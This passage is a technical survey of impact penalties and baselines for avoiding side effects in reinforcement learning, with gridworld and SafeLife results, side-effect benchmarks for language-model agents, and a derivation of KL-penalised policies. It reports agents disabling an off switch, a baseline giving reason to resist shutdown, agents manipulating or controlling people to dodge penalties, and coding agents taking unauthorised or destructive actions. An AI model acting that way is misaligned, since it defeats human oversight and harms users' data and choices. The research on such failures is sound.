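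Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases that the agent can break but not repair. There are four possible states, depending on which vases are whole. Suppose both are whole in the baseline. Breaking one makes two of the four states unreachable, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

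The Box environment tests for this problem. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back, but the agent would end up on the other side of it. The agent can't return to exactly the original state after taking either path, so unreachability gives both the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility give a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner.

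Attainable utility doesn't need reward functions that are about boxes or vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that this works because the same events help or hinder many different goals. For example, a trapped box affects any goal whose reward depends on the box's position.

Designers can also choose between a truncated measure, which penalises only losses, and an absolute measure, which penalises gains as well. The relative reachability formula above is truncated, but either version can be used with relative reachability or attainable utility.

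### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and measure with Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much total reward to expect after each action. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and for the last 1,000 it stopped exploring and took the action it rated best. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best.

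The agents never observed the performance score used to judge them. On the scaled version of this score, 1 is the behaviour the designer wanted and 0 is the failure the environment tests for.

| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 with relative reachability or attainable utility | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 with discounted unreachability or relative reachability | High |
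| Box | 0 | Near 1, but 0 with unreachability | Near 1, but 0 with unreachability | Near 1, but 0 with unreachability |

In the Box environment, the measure determined the result regardless of the baseline. In the two belt environments, agents penalised against the wrong baseline did worse than agents with no penalty. An agent without a penalty usually left the sushi alone because it had nothing to gain from taking it, and it almost always left the rescued vase alone too.

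The scores of 0 are stronger evidence than the high scores. The researchers used the hidden performance score to choose each penalty's strength, so a 0 means that none of the eight strengths worked. The high scores may overstate how well a penalty would work in practice, because a designer who needs an impact penalty probably can't calculate the hidden score and might choose a worse strength.

Some penalties did not cause the failure we would expect from their baseline. For example, unreachability with the starting-state baseline did not cause interference in the Sushi environment. The agent can't return to the starting state there whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1. A constant penalty can't favour one route over another of the same length, and the agent behaved much as if it had no penalty.

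In the Vase environment, undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted, truncated relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can still put it back and let it break, so it hasn't lost access to any state. The rescue therefore incurs no penalty under these measures, and the agent has nothing to offset. With discounting, the rescue does incur a penalty, because the agent is now some steps away from the baseline state, where the vase is broken. At five steps and γ = 0.99, unreachability is 0.049. This penalty is small, but the agent incurs it repeatedly, and it doesn't lose any reward by putting the vase back.

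The absolute version of relative reachability also led to offsetting, with or without discounting, because an intact vase makes extra states reachable and the measure counts this gain as a change. Discounted attainable utility with truncation sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because learning had not converged, according to Krakovna and colleagues. Across the three environments, the best combinations were the stepwise baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility, and the inaction baseline with undiscounted, truncated relative reachability.

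Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison using agents that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. One agent used relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and the others used attainable utility. The agent with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to stop a pallet that was moving towards a person, and both agents with the inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on its belt. The agents with the stepwise baseline did neither.

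Because the two studies agree, a programming error is unlikely to explain their results. Researchers designed these environments to bring out interference and offsetting, so the results don't show how often either would happen elsewhere.

### The off switch

Another environment, which Turner and colleagues introduced, tests whether an agent lets people stop it. An off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables the switch within the first two steps. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

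| Baseline | What the measure counts | Q-learning agents (Krakovna) | Planning agents (Turner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Gains and losses | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Inaction | Losses only | Disabled it | Disabled it |
| Inaction | Gains and losses | Left the switch alone | Left it alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Not tested | Disabled it |
| Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Not tested | Left it alone |

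Both inaction baselines compare the agent with one that does nothing and is soon switched off. An agent that is off can't get any reward, so its attainable reward is 0 for every reward function. Suppose that disabling the switch raises the average attainable reward to 10. A measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for this increase, while one that also counts gains gives a penalty of 10. But counting gains also penalises improvements that people would welcome, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can stop the agent from making them.

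The studies report different results for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent left the switch alone under all their penalties with this baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that their agent left it alone only when the penalty strength λ was above 1, higher than their standard setting of 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best strength from a wide range, which may explain the difference.

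The result for measures that count only losses also depends on how the simulation represents a shutdown. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the result doesn't hold in an environment where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

### What later work still uses

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with 1,000 states requires a million comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that this was impractical beyond gridworlds. Later researchers have mostly kept the comparison between an action and inaction but changed what they measure.

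In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose the stepwise baseline over the other two for the reasons the gridworld experiments illustrate. Their penalty averages losses over random reward functions. They tested it in a gridworld modelled on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child. When an empty vat stood in the agent's way, the penalty raised the share of vats left unbroken from 3.8 to 99.5 per cent.

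When a person was trapped in the vat, an agent with no penalty freed them 98.7 per cent of the time, but only because it smashed the vat to take a shortcut. The penalty reduced this to 0.3 per cent. Adding a reward for improving the person's prospects raised it to 99.8 per cent. The stepwise baseline had removed the incentives to interfere and to offset, but gave the agent no reason to help anyone.

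*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility as one of five objectives in strict order of priority, with deferring to people first and the task last. In the version with a single decision, "do nothing" is an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is, and the agent can't choose it. On the sushi belt, the dish would keep moving if the agent stood still, but the imaginary action would freeze it in place. The baseline is therefore the state just before the action, which is closer to a starting-state baseline that resets at every step than to true inaction.

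For agents that run on language models, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace attainable rewards with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty adds up the absolute differences:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

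Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the default action. The overseers don't have to agree about what the agent should do. An action gets a large penalty if many of them score it very differently from the default, and the comparison restarts at each step, as with the stepwise baseline.

Doing nothing is not always a natural alternative for an agent that handles someone's email. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging for each action as an insurer might, by comparing its risk with that of a safer action that serves the same purpose. The safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for making a trade is simulating it. A contract fixes these defaults in advance. Otherwise, the agent's operator could see the charge and then pick a default that lowered it, much as a bargainer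 gains by choosing a convenient fallback.

Some work on tools for language-model agents still considers reversibility but does not use the full impact penalty. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), for example, cites relative reachability as a precedent for a system in which each tool declares how far its actions can be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished models. In one such test, a language model imitates the real tools, so risky actions do no damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the inaction baseline as typical of research on side effects, but distinguishes it from baselines used elsewhere to measure an agent's performance rather than its effect on its environment.

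Commercial coding models have also shown a problem that resembles interference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to an impact penalty, so it isn't evidence about the starting-state baseline. To address the problem, OpenAI trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This discourages one kind of interference directly, without defining a baseline state. OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.6 still had a separate section on accidental data destruction, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

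## Delayed effects, useful repair and unsafe inaction

The stepwise inaction baseline did well in the belt tests because it isolates the effect of the agent's last action. For the same reason, it can easily miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building at step 1, and the vase hits the ground and breaks at step 4. At step 1 the vase is falling but still whole, so there is no damage to count. By step 4, skipping the agent's last action wouldn't have saved the vase, so it is broken in the baseline too, and a measure that counts broken vases never adds a penalty.

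### Simulating both futures

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. One rollout starts from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and the penalty compares them step by step:

Σₖ wₖ·d(Iᵏ(sₜ), Iᵏ(s′ₜ))

Here Iᵏ(s) is again the state after k idle steps, and the weights wₖ can make distant steps count for less. In the vase example, the first future ends with the vase in pieces and the second with the vase still in the agent's hand, so the agent is penalised for the breakage as soon as it lets go. At step 2 the vase is falling in both futures, so the agent isn't penalised again.

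Rollouts need a model of what happens when the agent is idle, and they catch only the harm that this model predicts. They also misjudge actions that make sense only as part of a series. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a jump, where the simulated agent takes off and then does nothing, so it can't prepare to land. They suggest simulating other policies after the action, such as the one the agent is actually following.

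### The open door

Rollouts can predict a harm correctly and still give the agent no reason to prevent it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a store. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The agent can walk straight to the store or close the door first.

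Suppose reaching the store earns 10, the time spent closing the door subtracts 1, a broken vase counts as 5, and the penalty strength λ is 1. For simplicity, the inaction baseline adds its penalty only once, at the end.

| Penalty | Charge if the door stays open | Charge if the agent closes it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts, losses only | 0 | 0 | Leave it open |
| Stepwise, rollouts, losses only | 5 | 5 | Leave it open |
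| Stepwise, rollouts, losses and gains | 5 | 10 | Leave it open |
| Inaction | 5 | 0 | Close it |

With stepwise rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 5 when it opens the door, because if it then did nothing, the door would stay open and the vase would break. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door doesn't remove the earlier penalty. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door adds another 5, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

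A stronger penalty doesn't make the agent close the door. When the penalty counts only losses, the agent scores 10 − 5λ if it leaves the door open and 9 − 5λ if it closes it, so leaving it open always scores 1 more. Above λ = 2, the agent does best to stay at home. The inaction baseline compares the result with a world in which the agent never left and the vase is whole, so closing the door scores 9 and leaving it open scores 5.

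Simulating the agent's own policy would help only partly. An agent that planned to close the door would receive no penalty for opening it. But if it chose its plan again at each step, it could decide once outside to leave the door open and save time.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Victoria Krakovna's username) gives a more dangerous example. A car has to accelerate to set off and then keeps rolling unless the agent brakes, and a red light and a pedestrian are ahead. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the baseline includes the collision, so braking doesn't cancel the earlier penalty and may add to it. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

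### Repairing harm without undoing the task

In both the vase belt and open door examples, the agent can undo something it did earlier. Putting a rescued vase back on the belt defeats the purpose of the rescue, while closing the door removes a harm that was never part of the errand. The inaction baseline rewards both kinds of undoing, and the stepwise baseline rewards neither. A designer therefore has to choose between penalising delayed effects properly and preventing the agent from offsetting its own work.

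Vika proposes keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The designer rewards the agent for every step the vase is off the belt, rather than once for taking it off. In the earlier 20-step example, the penalty was 16 for leaving the vase off from step 2 onwards and 2 for putting it back at step 4. If each step with the vase off the belt earns 1 and λ is 1, leaving it off now scores 19 − 16 = 3 and putting it back scores 2 − 2 = 0. But the reward must be large enough relative to the penalty. At λ = 1.5 the scores are −5 and −1, and the agent would do better never to touch the vase.

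Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A state can count as finished and still contain other harm. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it accept that harm.
- Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that runs a factory, for instance, earns reward as it goes along.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

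Vika also proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the belt example, the baseline restarts once the vase is safe, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it off the belt but is penalised for letting it break. In the door example, the agent gets no reward before it reaches the store, so its actions are still compared with staying at home. Rollouts at each restart and at the end detect harm that hasn't happened yet. The method assumes that rewards are rare and given only when a task is really complete. If a designer added a small reward for getting through the door, to speed up learning, the baseline would restart with the door open and the agent would again have no reason to close it.

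Lindner and colleagues would rather use a causal graph to identify the task's effects directly. If the task is to reach a goal state, its effects are whatever that state causes, and the agent may undo anything except those effects. The rescued vase stays whole because it is off the belt, so its survival is an effect of the task and the agent shouldn't undo it. The vase in the house breaks because the door is open, not because the agent is at the store, so the agent may close the door.

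This test gives the right answer in both examples, but someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem. The test also protects everything the goal causes, including harm. If a parcel delivered to the right address blocks a fire exit, the test protects the blocked exit because the delivery caused it.

### Keeping later tasks possible

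Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues begin instead by asking why side effects matter at all. They answer that we may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. For example, an agent that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it.

They turn this into an extra reward. A future task i asks the agent to reach some goal state, and its value from state s, written Vᵢ(s), is the discounted reachability of that goal, γᴺ. The agent doesn't know which task will come next, so it receives an average over tasks:

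r_aux(s) = β·D(s)·Σᵢ F(i)·Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of task i, and in the paper every state is equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. β sets the weight on future tasks.

On its own, this reward leads to interference. Future tasks that involve the sushi become impossible once the person has eaten it, so the agent gains by taking the dish away. To prevent this, the method adds a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and runs it from the start for as long as the agent has been acting. This gives a second state, s′. Two imaginary agents then set out for the same goal, one from s and one from s′, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it. If nothing is random, the value of the task becomes

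Vᵢ(s, s′) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

With γ = 0.9, a goal that is two steps from s′ and five steps from s is worth 0.59 instead of 0.81, so the agent loses value by making the goal harder to reach. If the agent brings the goal within one step, the value stays at 0.81. If the goal is impossible to reach from s′, it is worth nothing wherever the agent is, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi to keep that goal reachable.

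The paper also gives interference a formal definition. Remove the task reward, so that only the extra reward is left, and let W_π(s₀) be the discounted total that policy π collects from the starting state. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy beats the baseline policy π′:

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy. Suppose the world has only two states, one with the dish uneaten and one with it eaten. Without the filter, the agent gains by protecting the dish unless tasks that need it eaten are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need it uneaten. At γ = 0.99, they would have to be at least 100 times as likely.

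The filter removes the incentive in any deterministic environment. An agent following π′ gets Vᵢ(s′) for every task at every step. Any other policy gets the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), which can never exceed Vᵢ(s′), so it cannot collect more in total.

This guarantee covers interference but not offsetting. In the deterministic case, the method gives the same incentives as truncated relative reachability with an inaction baseline. In the earlier gridworlds, the discounted form of that penalty led the agent to put the rescued vase back. The method relies on the task reward to prevent such offsetting.

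It also doesn't cover random events. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a visitor who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should let the visitor knock it over when that was going to happen, and shouldn't break the vase the rest of the time. That requires knowing what this particular visitor would have done. A programmer can find this out in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but nobody can do so with a real visitor.

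The experiments used the Sushi and Box gridworlds, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which an agent collecting coins can push boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. The table gives the average number of interfering acts or side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
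| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Neural network, no baseline policy | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network, baseline policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The last two rows use a small neural network to estimate the future-task values instead of computing them exactly. This made the method feasible on the three-box puzzle, where it removed about two-thirds of the side effects. The baseline policy changed only the sushi result, as expected, because nothing in the other worlds moves unless the agent moves it.

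The researchers set β to the highest value at which the agent still earned full task reward or, with the network, 90 per cent of it. A designer could do the same without a hidden safety score, which makes these results more realistic than those of the earlier gridworld study. But no environment contained anything like the open door, so the case for measuring from the start of the episode still rests on that example.

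### When doing nothing is dangerous

The future-tasks paper takes its baseline policy as given. The policy is meant to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, on the grounds that the agent isn't responsible for what would have happened anyway. This reasoning is harder to accept when the agent already controls something.

Lindner and colleagues use the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The inaction baseline is no safer if the agent took over from a person while the car was moving. Suppose that on a bend, one idle step is enough to hit the barrier. A measure that counts gains penalises the agent for steering safely, while one that counts only losses doesn't penalise it for scraping the barrier, because the idle car would have fared worse. Rollouts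 don't solve this, since an idle driver soon crashes in both of the futures they compare.

An expert could write a safe default policy by hand, but Lindner and colleagues say this takes time and isn't always feasible. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens and using that as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand decisions to a person. The baseline is what an agent would achieve if it always handed them over. Overman and Bayati faced a milder version of the problem in text-based games with no "do nothing" option, and used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the default.

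Turner warns that comparing each action with the present state, rather than with an imagined idle driver, gives the agent a strong reason to resist shutdown. The agent is running now, so letting someone switch it off would count as a very large change.

In some environments inaction is safe but almost any action has many later effects. The weather is the standard example, since a small disturbance today can alter which days are wet next month. Even walking across a field can therefore lead to a very different future from the one that would have followed if the agent had stayed still. A large penalty weight λ stops the agent from ever moving, but a λ small enough to let it move may be too weak to stop it from causing a hurricane. The problem is worse for a more capable agent, which can foresee more of the differences.

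Lindner and colleagues point out that the problem is serious only when ordinary actions have such effects. If only firing a weapon had them, a penalty that prevented firing would do little harm. Describing the world more coarsely can help, for instance by recording total sales instead of each customer's purchases. But the weather shows up even in a coarse description, and an advanced system might change how it describes the world to predict better.

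They also suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular futures. Walking across the field may change which days are wet without predictably changing the chance of rain on any given day. Averaging over all disturbances from outside the agent would then leave almost no difference to penalise.

This conflicts with what the visitor example calls for. An agent could save the vase every time the visitor was about to knock it over, and break it itself on one in nine of the other occasions. The chance of a broken vase would still be 10 per cent, so a penalty based only on that probability would be zero despite both kinds of interference. A comparison with one particular future would detect the interference, but in a chaotic world, where small actions can change the weather, it would also penalise the agent for those changes.

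### People who react to the agent

People notice what an agent does and change their plans. If an agent publishes a design for a cheaper battery and thousands of factories retool, the agent's designer has to decide whether to count the factories' choices as the agent's impact.

If the penalty doesn't count people's reactions, the agent can avoid it by manipulating people. For example, an agent that would incur a large penalty for demolishing a building could persuade the owner to demolish it instead. If the penalty does count people's reactions, the agent can reduce it by controlling people to prevent those reactions. It might keep a design secret or, before publishing it, restrict what factories can do.

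The baseline affects which of these problems is worse. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the agent mostly isn't penalised for people's reactions, because by the time they happen they are in the baseline too. With rollouts, the penalty at the time of acting includes the reactions the agent predicts, so it has a reason to limit them in advance but no reason to stop people afterwards. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is penalised for as long as the world differs from the baseline. If it deflected an asteroid, it would go on being penalised for everything people did with the rest of their lives, since in the baseline they would be dead.

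An agent penalised for people's reactions won't necessarily try to control them. Confining people is a large change, and a measure that registered their lost choices would penalise it. The agent might then avoid influencing people more than the task requires, which most designers would welcome. However, relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can reach or earn, so they register a person's lost choices only if the loss also changes the agent's own prospects.

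### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced test environments with billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. They are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. Cells next to the agent cannot spawn or die, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching. The task reward ignores the green cells, and the safety score measures how much the agent disturbs them.

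In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted attainable utility to SafeLife. They trained a network to compress random views of the game into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. A second network learned how much of this reward the agent could earn after each action.

The researchers trained the agent with a penalty that used the stepwise baseline, as in the gridworlds, but scored its safety against the inaction baseline. The score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the world had run without the agent.

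They also trained an agent with a starting-state penalty, which charged it for every cell that differed from its original value.

| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells (easy) | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, lower reward than attainable utility |
| Remove red cells (easy) | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects and lower reward than attainable utility |
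| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and lower reward than attainable utility |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The starting-state penalty worked well against side effects in the first three tasks. Little changes in those tasks unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is close to the baseline the safety score uses. In the last task, new cells keep appearing on their own, and the penalty counts them too. The agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This fits the earlier objection to the starting-state baseline, but the two penalties also used different measures, so the baseline may not be the only cause.

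Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the first task only, and mostly tested agents in the environments where they had trained. Attainable utility still reduced side effects in a separate test on the first task, with a new environment for every episode. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They also note that an agent's effects may be too far away to change its own prospects. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner gives the example of breaking vases on the other side of the planet.

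### Side effects in language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents usually compare the agent's changes with the changes it was allowed to make, or with a correct result written in advance. Few compare them with what would have happened without the agent.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked every change against the list. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous, for instance when two emails matched the description and the model forwarded one without asking. Rates ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In a smaller study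 on some of the tasks, telling three models to ask for confirmation cut their violations by 52 to 71 per cent, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) comes closest to a starting-state baseline. It compares an office database before and after the agent's work, and fails the agent for any change that isn't on the task's list. This gives the same result as an inaction baseline in a sandbox where only the agent acts, but in a real office it would also fail the agent for colleagues' edits. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead compares the final database with a specified correct one in 507 business tasks, and counts duplicate records and changes to unrelated items as side effects.

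These tests also treat repair differently. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong calendar entry and then restores it exactly. *Agent-Diff* would find no difference between the two databases, while *Task Success Is Not Enough* would still count the unauthorised deletion. Checking each action prevents an agent from hiding a mistake by reversing it, but gives the agent no credit for the repair.

In real use, damage seems to be less frequent but sometimes serious. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and sorted the problems by what they damaged, without using a baseline state. In 90.5 per cent of the episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Of the 1,372 cases of damage to a system, about three-quarters affected code or the task at hand. Only 11 cases were in the most severe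 category, and 5 of those affected something outside the project.

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the rate of destructive actions in simulated use rose from 0.003 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 0.019 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI linked the newer model's behaviour to its tendency to treat anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as allowed. These rates are far below the 15.2 per cent in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, partly because they count only destructive actions and partly because that paper built its tasks around traps.

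*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests how well agents repair harm. For one part of its scoring guide, the grader checks whether the agent broke anything valuable or necessary while fixing the problem. For example, an agent scores well if it removes only the infected user's files and then checks the important software packages. The guide doesn't measure distance from any earlier or imagined state, so the grader has to decide what was worth keeping.

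## How a KL penalty reweights the reference policy

A short formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty for any reward, penalty strength and reference policy. This makes the baseline's effect easier to work out than it is for impact penalties, where researchers had to run simulations to learn what each baseline does to an agent.

### Training from human feedback

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual three stages of training a language model from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good replies. People then compare pairs of its replies to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts which reply a person will prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, usually with the first-stage model as the reference.

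Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

A reply whose reward is 1 higher than another's should therefore win 73 per cent of comparisons between them. The win rate depends only on the difference between the rewards, so their zero point is arbitrary, as it is for utilities.

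Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used an early version of this method to make GPT-2 continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Trained with only 5,000 human comparisons, the model produced text that labellers preferred to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to encourage varied text, to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to keep the text coherent and on topic, which mattered because the labellers judged only style. In a test where a program scored how positive the text was, letting the policy move further from the reference earned more reward but produced less natural text.

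Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add that a policy trained on reward alone does best by always giving the reply with the highest reward. This would be a problem even with a perfect reward model, because someone who asked for a new poem every morning would get the same excellent poem each time.

### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, the objective is

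J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Rafailov and colleagues find the best policy by rewriting this as a single KL divergence.

1. Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

   J(π) = −β·Σ_y π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

2. The quantities π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) don't usually add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a policy:

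   π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

3. Putting π* into the first equation gives

   J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the equation in step 3 as an exact identity, so the equation also shows how far below the best policy any other policy scores. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, an even reference and β = 1, a policy that gave the better reply 90 per cent of the time scored 0.53. The best policy gives it 73 per cent of the time and scores 0.62.

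### What cancels and what doesn't

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies each reply's factor and Z by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

Changing the reference policy has no such escape. The factors exp(r(y)/β) stay as they were, so any change in the reference probabilities changes π*.

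Splitting the penalty in two shows what the reference contributes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y)·log π_ref(y)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, −Σ_y π(y)·log π(y), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more replies. The objective is then

E[r(y) + β·log π_ref(y)] + β·H(π)

So the reference policy acts as an extra reward of β·log π_ref(y), which no labeller supplied, on top of the reward from human comparisons.

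Suppose the first of two replies earns 0 and the second earns 1. The table gives the second reply's share under the best policy.

| Reference policy | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 21.6% | 40.5% | 99.98% |

With the second reference and β = 1, the extra reward is −0.22 for the first reply and −1.61 for the second. This gives the first reply an advantage of 1.39, which is larger than the second reply's lead of 1 from the human comparisons. At β = 0.1, this advantage falls to 0.14. The first reply is worse, but it remains more common than the second as long as β is above 0.72.

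Lowering β also reduces the weight on entropy. Even with the neutral reference in the top row, the better reply's probability rises from about three-quarters to nearly one.

### The reference policy as a prior

Bayes' rule updates beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility explains the evidence, then rescaling so the results add to 1. Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for π* has the same form. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward.

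In the two-reply example, we can subtract 1 from both rewards without changing the optimal policy. The rewards are then −1 and 0, and we can use their exponentials, 0.37 and 1, as the chances that a reviewer approves each reply. Out of 1,000 replies from the (0.8, 0.2) reference, 800 are the first reply, and the reviewer approves about 294 of them. The other 200 are the second reply, and the reviewer approves them all. The second reply therefore makes up 200 of the 494 approved replies, or 40.5 per cent, as in the table.

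Setting β to 0.1 is like requiring ten independent approvals. The first reply would then survive about once in 22,000 attempts, so almost all the replies that remain would be the second one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the reward, and a very weak one as taking the reward for absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this reading as separating the choice of a target policy from the method of reaching it. One method is training, and another is to sample from the reference policy and discard unacceptable replies, as the imaginary reviewer does. A developer who wants a model never to swear can give replies with swear words a factor of 0 and all others a factor of 1, which leaves the relative probabilities of the clean replies unchanged. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for whole sequences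 of states, so the result also covers agents that take many steps.

Korbak and colleagues go further and credit the method's success to the KL divergence rather than to reward maximisation. Training on reward alone makes text degenerate, while some methods work well without reinforcement learning by minimising a divergence from the same target. They concede that their view is little help in choosing β.

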